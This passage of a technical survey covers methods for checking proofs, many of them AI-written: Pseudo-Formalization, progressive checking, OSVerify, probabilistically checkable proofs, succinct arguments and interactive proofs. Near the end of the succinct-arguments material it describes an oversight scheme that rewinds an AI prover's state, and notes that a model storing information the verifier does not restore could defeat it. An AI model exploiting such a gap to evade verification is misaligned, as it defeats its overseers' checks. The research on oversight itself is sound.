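They illustrate the method with a machine-written solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution first proves that a certain set S cannot contain both d and −d. Much later, the proof of Lemma 5.1 treats this result as meaning that all the nonzero members of S have the same sign. That is a stronger claim, since the set {1, −2} contains neither member's negative, but its members have different signs. A reader who remembers only that the earlier result concerned signs could easily miss the change. In the Pseudo-Formal version, the earlier statement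 appears next to the proof that uses it, and the model caught the error.

### Results on three benchmarks

Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with a direct one, in which the same model reads the whole original proof and lists its errors. They measured recall, the share of known errors that a method finds, and precision, the share of its reported errors that match known ones.

One test of Pseudo-Formalization used Hard2Verify, a benchmark of 200 AI-written solutions to 80 problems at the level of the IMO or the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Experts have labelled every step as correct or incorrect. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, Pseudo-Formalization and the comparison method both found about 90% of the incorrect steps, but Pseudo-Formalization flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. A mathematician checking the flagged steps would therefore find about as many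 real errors while wasting less time on false alarms.

For research mathematics, the team collected 100 papers whose authors had later announced a correction to a particular theorem, lemma or proposition, with 109 known errors in total. Both methods, again using GPT-5.4 mini, missed roughly 40% of these errors even after eight runs, though Pseudo-Formalization found more of them than the direct method and reported fewer errors that matched none of the known ones. Some of those unmatched reports may have been right, since authors announce only the mistakes they know about. But a report counted as a match if it named the right place, even if it gave the wrong reason. GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, so the 40% is a poor guide to what the best current models miss. Pseudo-Formalization kept its advantage when the team tried the smaller GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4 on 35 of the papers.

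The third benchmark avoids the problem of wrong reasons. It comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems problems from their own unpublished research. Two or three experts refereed each solution in the second batch. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 solutions on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct, and compiled 24 errors from the referees' reports. They used the stronger GPT-5.5 and let it search the web for definitions and cited theorems. In a single run, Pseudo-Formalization had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for the direct method. The difference in recall is encouraging, but it amounts to only three errors, about 16 found instead of 13. Repeated runs raised Pseudo-Formalization's recall to 0.71 and barely improved the direct method.

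### Rewriting and splitting

Pseudo-Formalization gives the verifier a clearer text and has it check that text in pieces. To separate the effects of these two changes, Barkallah and colleagues removed parts of the method and repeated the Hard2Verify test.

In one version they kept the rewrite but asked the model to find all the errors in a single call. This did better than reading only the original, but not as well as the full method. In another they skipped the rewrite and had the model check each step of the original solution in a separate call, with the whole solution in view. This took about as many calls as the full method, since a solution had 9.3 steps on average and a rewrite had 9.9 modules. The model raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. It took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as the direct method found in one call.

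Results were worse still when the model saw only the problem and a single step. It couldn't tell whether the step followed from earlier ones or relied on an earlier mistake. These tests suggest that much of the benefit comes from writing down what each part depends on, and that splitting helps mainly after that is done. Some of the benefit may also come from the extra computation, since a model that rewrites a proof has already worked through it once.

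Splitting alone did better in an earlier experiment with other models. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had models judge solutions to 204 olympiad-style problems, either as a whole or one step at a time with the full solution in view. Judging step by step raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 53% to 58% for QwQ-32B, from 61% to 69% for o1-mini and from 63% to 72% for Qwen3-32B, but lowered it from 76% to 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scoring may explain some of the difference from the Hard2Verify result. Guo and colleagues counted a solution as rejected if the model flagged any step, so each extra check gave a lenient model another chance to reject a flawed solution, even if it flagged the wrong step.

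Instructions that listed common types of error, such as guessing and circular reasoning, helped three of the four models more than splitting did. With that list, splitting helped most on long solutions. QwQ-32B's score rose from 72% to 85% on solutions with more than seven steps, and from 67% to 86% on those with more than nine. Only about a quarter of the solutions had more than seven steps, so these figures come from a small sample.

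### What a rewrite can hide

A translator can remove errors or introduce them. Suppose an author claims the result about neighbours for 50 numbers instead of 51. A translator model that has learned the correct theorem might inadvertently write 51 in the modular version. Every module would then pass, and the verifier would accept the author's false claim. If the translator instead drops a premise that the author stated, the verifier will flag a sound step.

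The second kind of mistake is easier to fix because it produces a flag that the model can compare with the original during calibration. The model has to notice an error that was silently repaired by rereading the original, since no flag points to it. On Hard2Verify, removing calibration made Pseudo-Formalization worse than the direct method, so the researchers could not simply trust the flags from the rewritten version. But during calibration the model also grades every original step afresh, so the result doesn't show how many of the flags came from bad translations.

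Barkallah and colleagues tell the translator not to repair, strengthen or reorganise the argument. For the First Proof solutions, they added stricter rules. If the author asserts a step without justification, the translator must leave it unjustified in the module. The translator must also keep any admission that the proof is incomplete, and must not merge steps that the author took in order, because this "can hide errors that only appear step by step". The model then checks the rewrite for discrepancies. In the Hard2Verify test, the translator had up to three attempts, after which the pipeline used the last version even if discrepancies remained. Dropping this check reduced the cost by about a quarter and made the results only slightly worse.

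Errors can also lie between modules. All the lemmas may be correct, but the theorem they support may not be the one the problem asked for, perhaps because the author added an assumption. The team therefore included a separate comparison of the theorem with the original problem in the First Proof test. For the research papers, they told the model to look during calibration for mistakes in unlabelled passages and mistakes that span several results.

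Inherited premises can also lead a verifier to accept an invalid citation. By the formal definition, a verifier gets the premises that a cited module states, but not those it inherits. Suppose a lemma inherits "n is odd" from its section, and the author later cites it in a section where n is even. A verifier given only the lemma's text could accept the citation. The format for competition proofs mostly avoids this problem by letting a proposition cite only its own lemmas and earlier propositions. The format for the First Proof solutions allows citations of much more distant modules, so the translator has to restate the assumptions that matter.

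The translation stage also requires computation that the theorem about context does not cover. A model must read the whole original proof to divide it up, and again during calibration. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write in the modular format from the start, which would remove the need for a translator.

### Splitting the original text

A verifier avoids translation errors if it divides the original text without rewriting it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared three ways of checking a proof repeatedly:

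- **Whole-proof checking:** the model reads the entire proof several times.
- **Fixed chunks:** the researchers cut the proof into chunks of at most k lines, and the model checks each chunk once.
- **Progressive checking:** the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on.

With n rounds, progressive checking needs at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 checks. The researchers call all three methods pessimistic because each rejects a proof as soon as any check flags a serious error. This saves work in the progressive method because a proof with an obvious mistake may need only one check, and only proofs that pass a round are inspected more closely.

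Cutting a solution after a fixed number of lines can split an argument, so the model always sees the full solution along with the chunk it has to check. This focuses the check on a few lines but doesn't reduce how much the model has to read, whereas a self-contained module can be checked without reading the rest. The difference may not matter much for competition solutions of a page or two, but it would for a proof of several hundred pages.

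Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 300 solutions to IMO-level problems that people had already graded. They used a balanced F1 score, defined as

2ab / (a + b),

where a is the share of correct proofs that the verifier accepts and b is the share of wrong proofs that it rejects. A single reading scored 0.780, and progressive checking with three rounds scored 0.849. The model accepted 92% of correct proofs with a single reading and 86% with progressive checking. By the formula, the share of wrong proofs it rejected rose from about 68% to 84%. It therefore missed about half as many wrong proofs, but rejected nearly twice as many that the graders had accepted.

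Progressive checking cost 1.4 cents per proof, compared with 0.6 cents for a single reading. Reading the whole proof twelve times scored slightly higher, at 0.87, but cost 7.1 cents. Progressive checking therefore achieved most of the improvement over a single reading at about a fifth of the price of twelve readings.

Huang and colleagues also tried taking a majority vote among several readings, which barely changed the results because a majority rarely catches an error that most readings miss. If a model has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error each time it reads a proof, and its readings are independent, the chance that a majority of eleven readings notices the error is only 8%. The chance that at least one notices it is 98%. But accepting an error report from any single reading also makes false alarms add up, as they do over many small steps, so a 2% false-alarm rate per reading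 becomes 20% over eleven.

### When the false alarms are real errors

Huang and colleagues then looked at proofs that the graders had marked correct but the progressive method had rejected. They sorted the models' objections by hand into critical errors, minor errors and nonsense.

| Model | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
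| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Half of the apparent false alarms from GPT-5-mini were critical errors that the human graders had missed, as were 8 of the 10 from Gemini 3 Pro Preview. If the sample is typical, the benchmark makes these models look worse than they are. But the method's developers classified the cases themselves, and the line between a critical and a minor error is partly subjective. The result also depends heavily on the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, raised nonsensical objections in 18 of 20 cases, so rejecting a proof after any flag from that model would be risky.

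### Confirming an error before rejecting

The rule is also risky for someone looking for the one correct proof among a machine's many attempts, because a false alarm could throw away the discovery. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore cap the share of correct proofs that a verifier may reject, and then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. Let p be the share of submitted proofs that are correct, f the share of correct proofs that the verifier rejects, and r the share of wrong proofs that it rejects. For every correct proof that reaches an expert, the expert has to read

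1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

proofs on average. If 10% of the proofs are correct and the verifier rejects 5% of those, raising r from 36% to 58% reduces the expert's reading from about seven proofs to five for each correct one.

The OSVerify system uses one model, the proposer, to find possible errors and another, the validator, to check them. The proposer searches the whole solution, then two parts of it, then parts of those, dividing the text at sensible places. The validator receives one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is not a real error, a minor one, or one serious enough to invalidate the solution. Both models always receive the full problem and solution, because checking pieces out of context can produce false objections. The validator gives 16 independent verdicts on each proposed error, and OSVerify rejects the solution if the share of "serious" verdicts on any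 one error reaches a chosen threshold.

The design relies on errors being easier to check than to find, just as a completed sudoku is easier to check than to solve. Finding an error means searching the whole argument, but once someone has pointed to a line and explained what is wrong with it, there is much less to check. Nie and colleagues measured this difference with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on First Proof solutions. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly separating correct from incorrect scores 1, the model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors.

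The next table gives the percentage of wrong solutions that each method rejected when allowed to reject at most 5% of correct ones. All methods used gpt-oss-120b. Putnam100 consists of solutions to Putnam problems, and FirstProof-Eval consists of solutions to First Proof problems.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Reject if any of 16 readings does | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
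| Reject if enough of 16 readings do | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A zero means that the method rejected too many correct solutions, so the researchers replaced it with a rule that accepts everything. The simple rule of rejecting a solution after any flag failed this way on two benchmarks and almost always on the third. With GPT-5-mini it also failed on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, but on Hard2Verify it stayed under the cap on rejecting correct solutions and rejected 82.9% of wrong ones, close to OSVerify's 85.7%. Whether the simple rule is good enough therefore depends on how often the model raises false alarms on the kind of proof being checked.

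The benchmarks contain so few correct solutions that a single false rejection can decide whether a method meets the 5% cap. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports 50 correct solutions in Putnam100, 37 in Hard2Verify and 35 in FirstProof-Eval, so the cap allows two false rejections on Putnam100 and one on each of the others. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds for these comparisons using the same solutions they were scoring, so every method with a threshold would probably do somewhat worse on new proofs.

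One experiment on Hard2Verify used Pseudo-Formalization to propose errors and OSVerify's validator to confirm them. With no false rejections allowed, adding the validator raised the share of wrong solutions rejected from 0% to 92.6%. Most of that gain seems to come from one correct solution that the validator kept from being rejected, because Pseudo-Formalization with ordinary voting already reached 89.6% under a 5% cap on false rejections, which allows only one. Under that cap, the validator raised the figure to 94.4%.

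OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens (word fragments) per Hard2Verify solution with gpt-oss-120b, and the validator used roughly half of them. Nie and colleagues found that OSVerify still did at least as well as repeated voting when both methods were allowed the same number of tokens.

They have also used OSVerify with stronger models on research papers. It found mistakes in all 11 of a set of OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after they were corrected. Liu describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found a mistake that affected three parts of the draft and proposed a correction for each. Liu helped to develop OSVerify and write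 the Manin paper, and both examples are successes. They show that OSVerify can find errors that other AI reviews miss, but not how many false alarms a mathematician would have to read for each error found.

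## Probabilistically checkable proofs: finding an error by reading a few places

In all the methods of the previous section, the verifier reads the whole argument at least once. Checking a random sample of steps is unreliable for a proof in ordinary text, though it would save a lot of reading when a machine-written proof runs to several thousand pages. Auditors can sample a million invoices because they can tolerate one bad invoice in a thousand, whereas a single false step can invalidate a whole proof. If one of a proof's 1,000 steps is false, a verifier who reads 20 steps at random finds it only 2% of the time, and would have to read 500 to find it half the time.

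Sampling works when errors are common. Suppose the author could rewrite the proof so that any error makes at least 10% of the possible local checks fail, where each check looks at only a few symbols. Then k random checks would catch an error with probability at least 1 − 0.9^k, which is 88% for 20 checks and 99% for 44. This probability doesn't depend on the proof's length, so 44 checks work as well for ten thousand pages as for ten. In the early 1990s, complexity theorists proved that a program can rewrite any formal proof in a form like this.

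### How one false step hides

*Lecture 1 in "Robust computation"* (Dinur, 2025) uses a bank statement to show why an error can be hard to find. Each line adds a transaction to the running balance above it. Suppose a dishonest bank takes £100 at line 600 of 1,000 by printing a balance that is £100 too low, then adds correctly to the end. Every balance from line 600 on is wrong, but only one of the 1,000 additions is. A customer who checks a few additions at random will probably miss it.

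The format of the proof has to make a well-hidden error impossible. Asking authors to copy each line many times, so that a bad line turns up everywhere, doesn't achieve this. Arora points out in *How NP Got a New Definition* that a dishonest author could leave out the bad copies, and the proof would still be wrong.

### What the PCP theorem states

The theorem about probabilistically checkable proofs, or PCPs, is usually written

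NP = PCP(O(log n), O(1)).

NP, as before, is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. The letter n stands for the length of the question. PCP(r, q) is the class of questions with a verifier that tosses r coins, uses the results to choose q bits of the written proof, and reads only those bits. The verifier has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the answer is "yes", some proof makes the verifier accept whatever the coins show.
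- **Soundness:** if the answer is "no", the verifier rejects every proof at least half the time, however cunningly the prover wrote it.

O(1) means that the number of bits read stays below a fixed limit, however large n is. O(log n) means that the number of coin tosses is at most a fixed multiple of log n. The limit on coin tosses keeps the proof short, because c·log₂ n tosses have only n^c possible outcomes. The verifier reads q bits for each outcome, so it can look at no more than q·n^c places in total, and the prover can leave out everything else. An ordinary NP verifier tosses no coins and reads the whole proof.

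The theorem covers formal mathematics because one question in NP is whether a given statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols. A single test has a 50% chance of catching a false claim, and the verifier can raise that chance by repeating the test with new random bits. According to Arora, reading 300 bits can reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The verifier always accepts a correct proof written in the right format.

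Checking a proof by reading only a few places requires a longer proof. Harsha and Sudan's *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity* describes a verifier that reads 16 bits and rejects false claims about half the time, but the proofs it reads are slightly longer than the cube of the original length. A proof of a million symbols would grow to more than 10¹⁸. Other constructions lengthen the proof far less.

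### How an encoding spreads an error

The simplest encoding shows where the extra length goes. It works with bits and a rule of addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose a prover claims that the bits a₁, …, aₙ solve a system of equations. Instead of writing down these n bits, the prover writes a table that gives, for every string x of n bits, the value

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ.

A function of this form is linear, and the table has 2ⁿ entries. Here are the tables for two three-bit solutions:

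| x | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a = 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The solutions differ in one bit, but their tables differ in four of their eight entries. Any two different solutions give tables that differ in exactly half their entries, even if the solutions have a thousand bits and differ in only one.

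The table also lets the verifier combine checks. Suppose the solution has to satisfy 1,000 equations, each of which states what some of the bits add up to, and it violates just one. A verifier who picks one equation at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the violation. Instead, the verifier can toss a coin for each equation and add up those that come up heads. The combined equation fails whenever it includes the violated one, which is half the time. (If several equations fail, violations can cancel out, but the chance is still exactly half.) To check the combined equation, the verifier needs only the sum of some of the bits of a, which is one entry of the table.

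All this assumes that the table really is linear, whereas a dishonest prover can write any bits at all. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test for this. The verifier picks two random strings x and y, reads three entries, and checks that

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y),

where x + y adds the strings bit by bit. A linear table always passes. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that if a table differs from every linear one in at least a share δ of its entries, the test rejects it with a probability of at least 2/9 or δ/2, whichever is smaller. A different proof improves this to δ. The test therefore has at least a 10% chance of rejecting a table that is 10% wrong, and 44 rounds, which read at most 132 entries, reject it at least 99% of the time.

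The proof relies on a vote. If f were linear, f(z) + f(x + z) would equal f(x) for every z, so each z casts a vote on what the entry at x should be. Let g(x) be the winner. If the test fails less than 2/9 of the time, the winner at every x gets more than two-thirds of the votes. For any x and y, each of these equations then holds for more than two-thirds of the strings z:

- g(x) = f(z) + f(x + z)
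- g(y) = f(z) + f(y + z)
- g(x + y) = f(x + z) + f(y + z)

Each equation fails for fewer than a third of the strings, so at least one z satisfies all three. Adding the three equations cancels every f term and leaves g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y), so g is linear. g is also close to f, because wherever the two differ, most of the votes contradict f and the test often fails.

### What a passed test establishes

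A prover who changes one entry in a huge linear table will almost certainly pass the test, so a pass can't show that the table is exactly linear. Enough passes make it very likely that the table is close to linear. Any two different linear tables differ in a large fraction of their entries, so a table close enough to one of them encodes exactly one candidate solution. The verifier still has to use the random sums to check whether that solution satisfies the equations.

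The prover might have corrupted an entry that the verifier needs for a sum. To find the value at a particular string s, the verifier therefore picks a random x and adds f(x) to f(x + s). Each of these two positions is random on its own, so the prover can't have targeted it. If 1% of the table is corrupt, the result is right at least 98% of the time.

As Dinur notes, a verifier could solve a linear system without a prover. For harder questions, the equations also include products of bits, so the prover supplies a second table for them. *Lecture 4*, by Harsha and Cotter, uses encodings of this kind to write, for any question in NP, a proof that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of places. But even a 100-bit solution needs a table with about 10³⁰ entries, so this is a step towards the PCP theorem but well short of it.

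### From transparent proofs to Dinur's proof

Babai, Fortnow and colleagues had found much shorter encodings in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991). They were thinking of proofs too long for one person to check, such as the classification of the finite simple groups, which one estimate put at 15,000 pages. They showed how to turn a formal proof of length N into a "transparent" one in time N^(1+ε), for any ε above zero. A verifier can then check the transparent proof in time that grows only as a power of log N, though the power increases as ε shrinks.

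Their encoding uses polynomials, which spread errors as linear functions do but need far fewer values. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree d agree at at most d points, so they differ almost everywhere on a long enough list of points.

Babai and colleagues also required the theorem's statement to be written in an error-correcting code. Otherwise, a verifier who reads only a few places might accept a correct proof of a slightly different claim, such as one about 51 numbers instead of 50. They imagined a single reliable PC monitoring a "herd of supercomputers" that ran untrustworthy software.

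Their verifier still reads more bits as the proof grows. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra reduced the number of bits by composing two verifiers. The outer verifier chooses a piece of the proof but doesn't read it in full. Instead, the inner verifier spot-checks an extra proof that the outer one would have accepted the piece. Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy then reduced the number of bits to a constant, which completed the PCP theorem.

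Thirteen years later Dinur (2005) posted a simpler proof. In the final version, *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (2007), she starts from problems such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. If a network has no valid colouring, its best colouring may violate this rule on only one link in 1,000. Each round of her method produces a larger system of constraints, in which even the best assignment violates at least twice the share of constraints as before, up to a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling is high enough, seven rounds raise 0.1% to at least 12.8%.

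Each round first adds links so that the network is well connected. For each point, the proof then lists colours for that point and all points within a few steps. A new check follows a short walk through the network and compares the lists at its two ends. Because the walk covers several old links, it is more likely to include a broken one than a check of a single link. The lists are longer than single colours, so a composition step shortens them before the next round. Each round multiplies the size of the system by at most a constant, and the number of rounds grows only as log n, so the final proof has polynomial length.

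### Holding the prover to one text

Spot checks work only if the prover fixes the text before learning where the verifier will look. A prover that answers questions as they arrive could pass every round of the linearity test without having a table. It would make up f(x) and f(y), then give their sum as f(x + y). Babai and colleagues suggested running a separate copy of the prover and asking it one of the same questions, chosen at random. If the answers differ, the verifier rejects.

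A prover could also send the whole encoded proof in advance, but that might be far more data than the original proof. Succinct arguments avoid this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The prover fingerprints the entries of the encoded proof, then pairs of those fingerprints, and so on until only one fingerprint is left, which it sends to the verifier. When the verifier requests an entry, the prover sends that entry along with the fingerprints that link it to the final one. For 2⁴⁰ entries, or about a trillion, each answer needs 40 fingerprints. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, 132 answers take about 170 kilobytes, whereas the full encoded proof takes 137 gigabytes even at one bit per entry.

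Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum trace these arguments to Joe Kilian, who relied on computational assumptions, and Silvio Micali, who worked in the random oracle model. Micali removed the exchange of messages by using the hash function to choose the positions to read. In *Computationally Sound Proofs*, he concluded that every computation has a short certificate of its correctness.

The word "argument" signals a weaker kind of soundness. Convincing certificates for false claims do exist, but a prover with realistic computing power should be unable to find one. In the hash-based designs this rests on some or all of three assumptions:

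- **Collision resistance:** nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint.
- **The random oracle model:** the hash function behaves like a perfectly random function. Real ones don't, and Chen, Chiesa and Spooner, in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, describe the substitution as heuristic.
- **Conjectures about codes:** many efficient systems assume that their error-correcting codes spread errors better than anyone has proved.

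*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several such conjectures, and Fenzi and Sanso (2025) report that some deployed systems use settings in this optimistic range. Disproving a conjecture removes a reason for confidence in those settings, but it does not necessarily show how to forge a certificate. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, has since invited people to use AI agents to work on stronger guarantees. Its *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) describes a public leaderboard for soundness bounds checked in Lean.

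Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, question whether oversight of AI should depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions, now that results found by AI are bringing such assumptions under closer scrutiny. They propose a method that needs no cryptography when the prover is a model on the verifier's own machine. The verifier saves the model's state once the model has fixed its text, and restores that state before every question. No answer can then depend on the other questions, unless the model can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't restore. In one comparison, the prover ran about twice as fast as that of an existing succinct argument. It skipped the hashing, computed parts of the encoded proof only when the verifier asked for them, and used a lower security setting.

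### Why this doesn't carry over to prose

Arora warns journal editors that the rewriting must start from a formal proof, "since computers do not understand English". So someone has to formalise the argument first, the slow work that Pseudo-Formalization is meant to avoid.

Some arguments can't be fully formalised because some steps rest on human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is reasonable. Theorists represent the person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no succinct argument can cover every computation that consults a random oracle. The reason, according to *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), is that a cheating prover can change one of the oracle's answers and carry out the rest of the computation honestly. The encoded proof is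 then consistent. The encoding spreads mistakes in how the prover uses the oracle's answers but not mistakes in the answers themselves, so the verifier can discover the false answer only by putting that question to the oracle.

Even for a formal proof, the encoded version is a long string of bits that is of little use to a reader. A failed check shows that there is an error but doesn't locate it in the original proof. A passed check certifies that the claim is true but doesn't explain why. Babai and colleagues guarantee that a claim which passes often enough has a correct proof, but the submitted proof may still contain errors. Similarly, a checker could confirm that 16/64 equals 1/4 even if the submitted working reached that answer by wrongly cancelling the sixes.

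### Redundancy without the encoding

An author of prose can borrow the use of redundancy to make a local error show somewhere else. For example, an author who claims that any 51 numbers from 1 to 100 include two with no common factor above 1 could add the smallest interesting case, that any 3 numbers from 1 to 4 include such a pair. If the author wrongly believed that half the numbers were enough, the added case would be "any 2 numbers from 1 to 4", and a reader would soon think of the counterexample 2 and 4. If the author wrote 50 by mistake but got the small case right, the two cases wouldn't match, because 3 is more than half of 4 but 50 is only half of 100.

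In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) apply redundancy to human judgement. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers change. A prover must then falsify more than that share of the answers to pass off a wrong result, so checking a random sample will probably catch a false one. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

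This method works poorly for an argument in which every step is essential. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 judgements and five people give an opinion on each. A prover can make one false step count as true by falsifying at most three opinions, 0.06% of the 5,000. Asking more people doesn't change the proportion much. Chen and colleagues' own example of a legal contract in which every passage must be right has this structure. Their method fits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, where a few can be wrong without changing the outcome.

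Guan and colleagues tested the idea on a task of that kind. They used a small classifier that predicts a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and took a majority vote over many different sets of six. They selected images on which the vote wasn't close, so a prover would typically have had to falsify about 30% of the votes to flip the result. The verifier had to look up only 74 to 80 votes, whether there were 256 or 67 million, to keep the chance of accepting a wrong result below one in a trillion. The experiment measured how much work it takes to check honest provers, and the protection against dishonest ones comes from the mathematical proof.

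Alternatively, the people who make the judgements can sign them digitally. A program can check a signature, so it can detect a changed answer as an ordinary formal error. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, show that signed answers make short, quickly checkable arguments possible for every computation with an oracle, if the signers are honest and the hash function is collision-resistant. The verifier doesn't have to ask the questions again, but somebody still has to answer each of them once.

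The closest test on language-model output uses redundancy that algebra already contains. If a model writes (x + 1)² = x² + 1, the two sides agree only at x = 0, so any other number exposes the mistake. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) built a program that picks out equations while the model is still writing its reasoning and compares the two sides at sampled values. If they differ, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after the equation, adds a remark that the line is incorrect, and lets the model continue. The researchers gave three open models 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, five times each.

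| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

Each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the models wrote 6–7% more text. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on answers with a flagged equation and hardly changed on the rest, which suggests that the flags caused the improvement. But the program also flagged equations in many answers that would have been right anyway. Without interruptions, Qwen3-30B got under 38% of its answers wrong, but more than half of all its answers contained an equation that the program would have flagged. Some of these equations may be mistakes that the model later corrected, and others may be false alarms.

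The program checks each equation separately, so it doesn't catch a misread problem, a bad strategy or a false claim made in words. Nobody seems to have built an encoding that would make such errors show up elsewhere in a text.

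## Interactive proofs and debate: questioning the author

A conversation with an author can be much shorter than a complete proof, because the author has to answer only the questions the reader asks, while a written argument has to answer every question a reader might ask. The reader gains from this only if the author can't predict the questions. An author who knew them all in advance could write out the whole conversation, and the reader would be back to checking a text.

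The spot checks in the previous section work only if the prover fixes the whole text before the verifier starts. In a conversation, the prover fixes one answer at a time, and each answer limits what it can say next.

### What an interactive proof is

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. In the definition given in MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, the verifier runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. It exchanges messages with a prover of unlimited power, then accepts or rejects. A class of yes-or-no questions has an interactive proof if completeness and soundness both hold with good odds: an honest prover gets a "yes" accepted with a probability of at least 2/3, and no prover gets a "no" accepted with a probability above 1/3. The exact fractions don't matter, because the verifier can repeat the conversation many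 times and go with the majority verdict. Theorists use IP for everything that has an interactive proof, and Adi Shamir proved that

IP = PSPACE.

PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that lasts at most n² moves on an n-by-n board. A written proof may need a reply to every move the opponent could make at every stage, and nobody knows how to keep such a proof short in general. Shamir's theorem means that a sufficiently powerful prover can still convince a polynomial-time verifier.

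### The sum-check protocol

Shamir's proof uses the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had devised shortly before. It lets a prover convince a verifier of what a polynomial's values add up to over a huge number of inputs. A small example is

g(x, y, z) = 2x³ + xz + yz.

The prover claims that the values of g at the eight inputs made of 0s and 1s add up to 12. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts.

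In the first round, the prover adds up the values for every choice of y and z but leaves x as a variable, X. The four terms are 2X³, 2X³ + X, 2X³ and 2X³ + X + 1, so it sends

8X³ + 2X + 1.

The verifier substitutes 0 and 1, gets 1 and 11, and confirms that they add up to 12. This shows only that the polynomial fits the claim. To test whether it is the right polynomial, the verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 3, and substitutes it. The result is 223, which is 21 modulo 101. The prover must now show that the values of g(3, y, z) add up to 21, which is the same kind of problem with one fewer variable.

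| Round | Prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 3 | 21 |
| 2 | Y + 10 | 10 + 11 = 21 | 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 10Z + 54 | 54 + 64 = 17 (mod 101) | 20 | 52 |

At the end, the verifier works out g(3, 7, 20) for itself, gets 52 and accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed a sum of 13. The true polynomial would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 8X³ + 3X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 12. When the verifier substitutes 3, it gets 24 instead of the correct 21. The prover then needs another false polynomial to defend this second false claim. Unless it gets lucky, its last claim won't match the value of g that the verifier computes.

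The prover gets lucky only if its false polynomial agrees with the true one at the random number. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so the chance is at most 3/101 in the first round. It is at most 1/101 in each of the other two rounds, because y and z appear only to the first power. The prover's total chance of success is therefore at most 5/101, or about 5%. With a prime near 2¹²⁸ instead of 101, it is less than one in 10³⁷.

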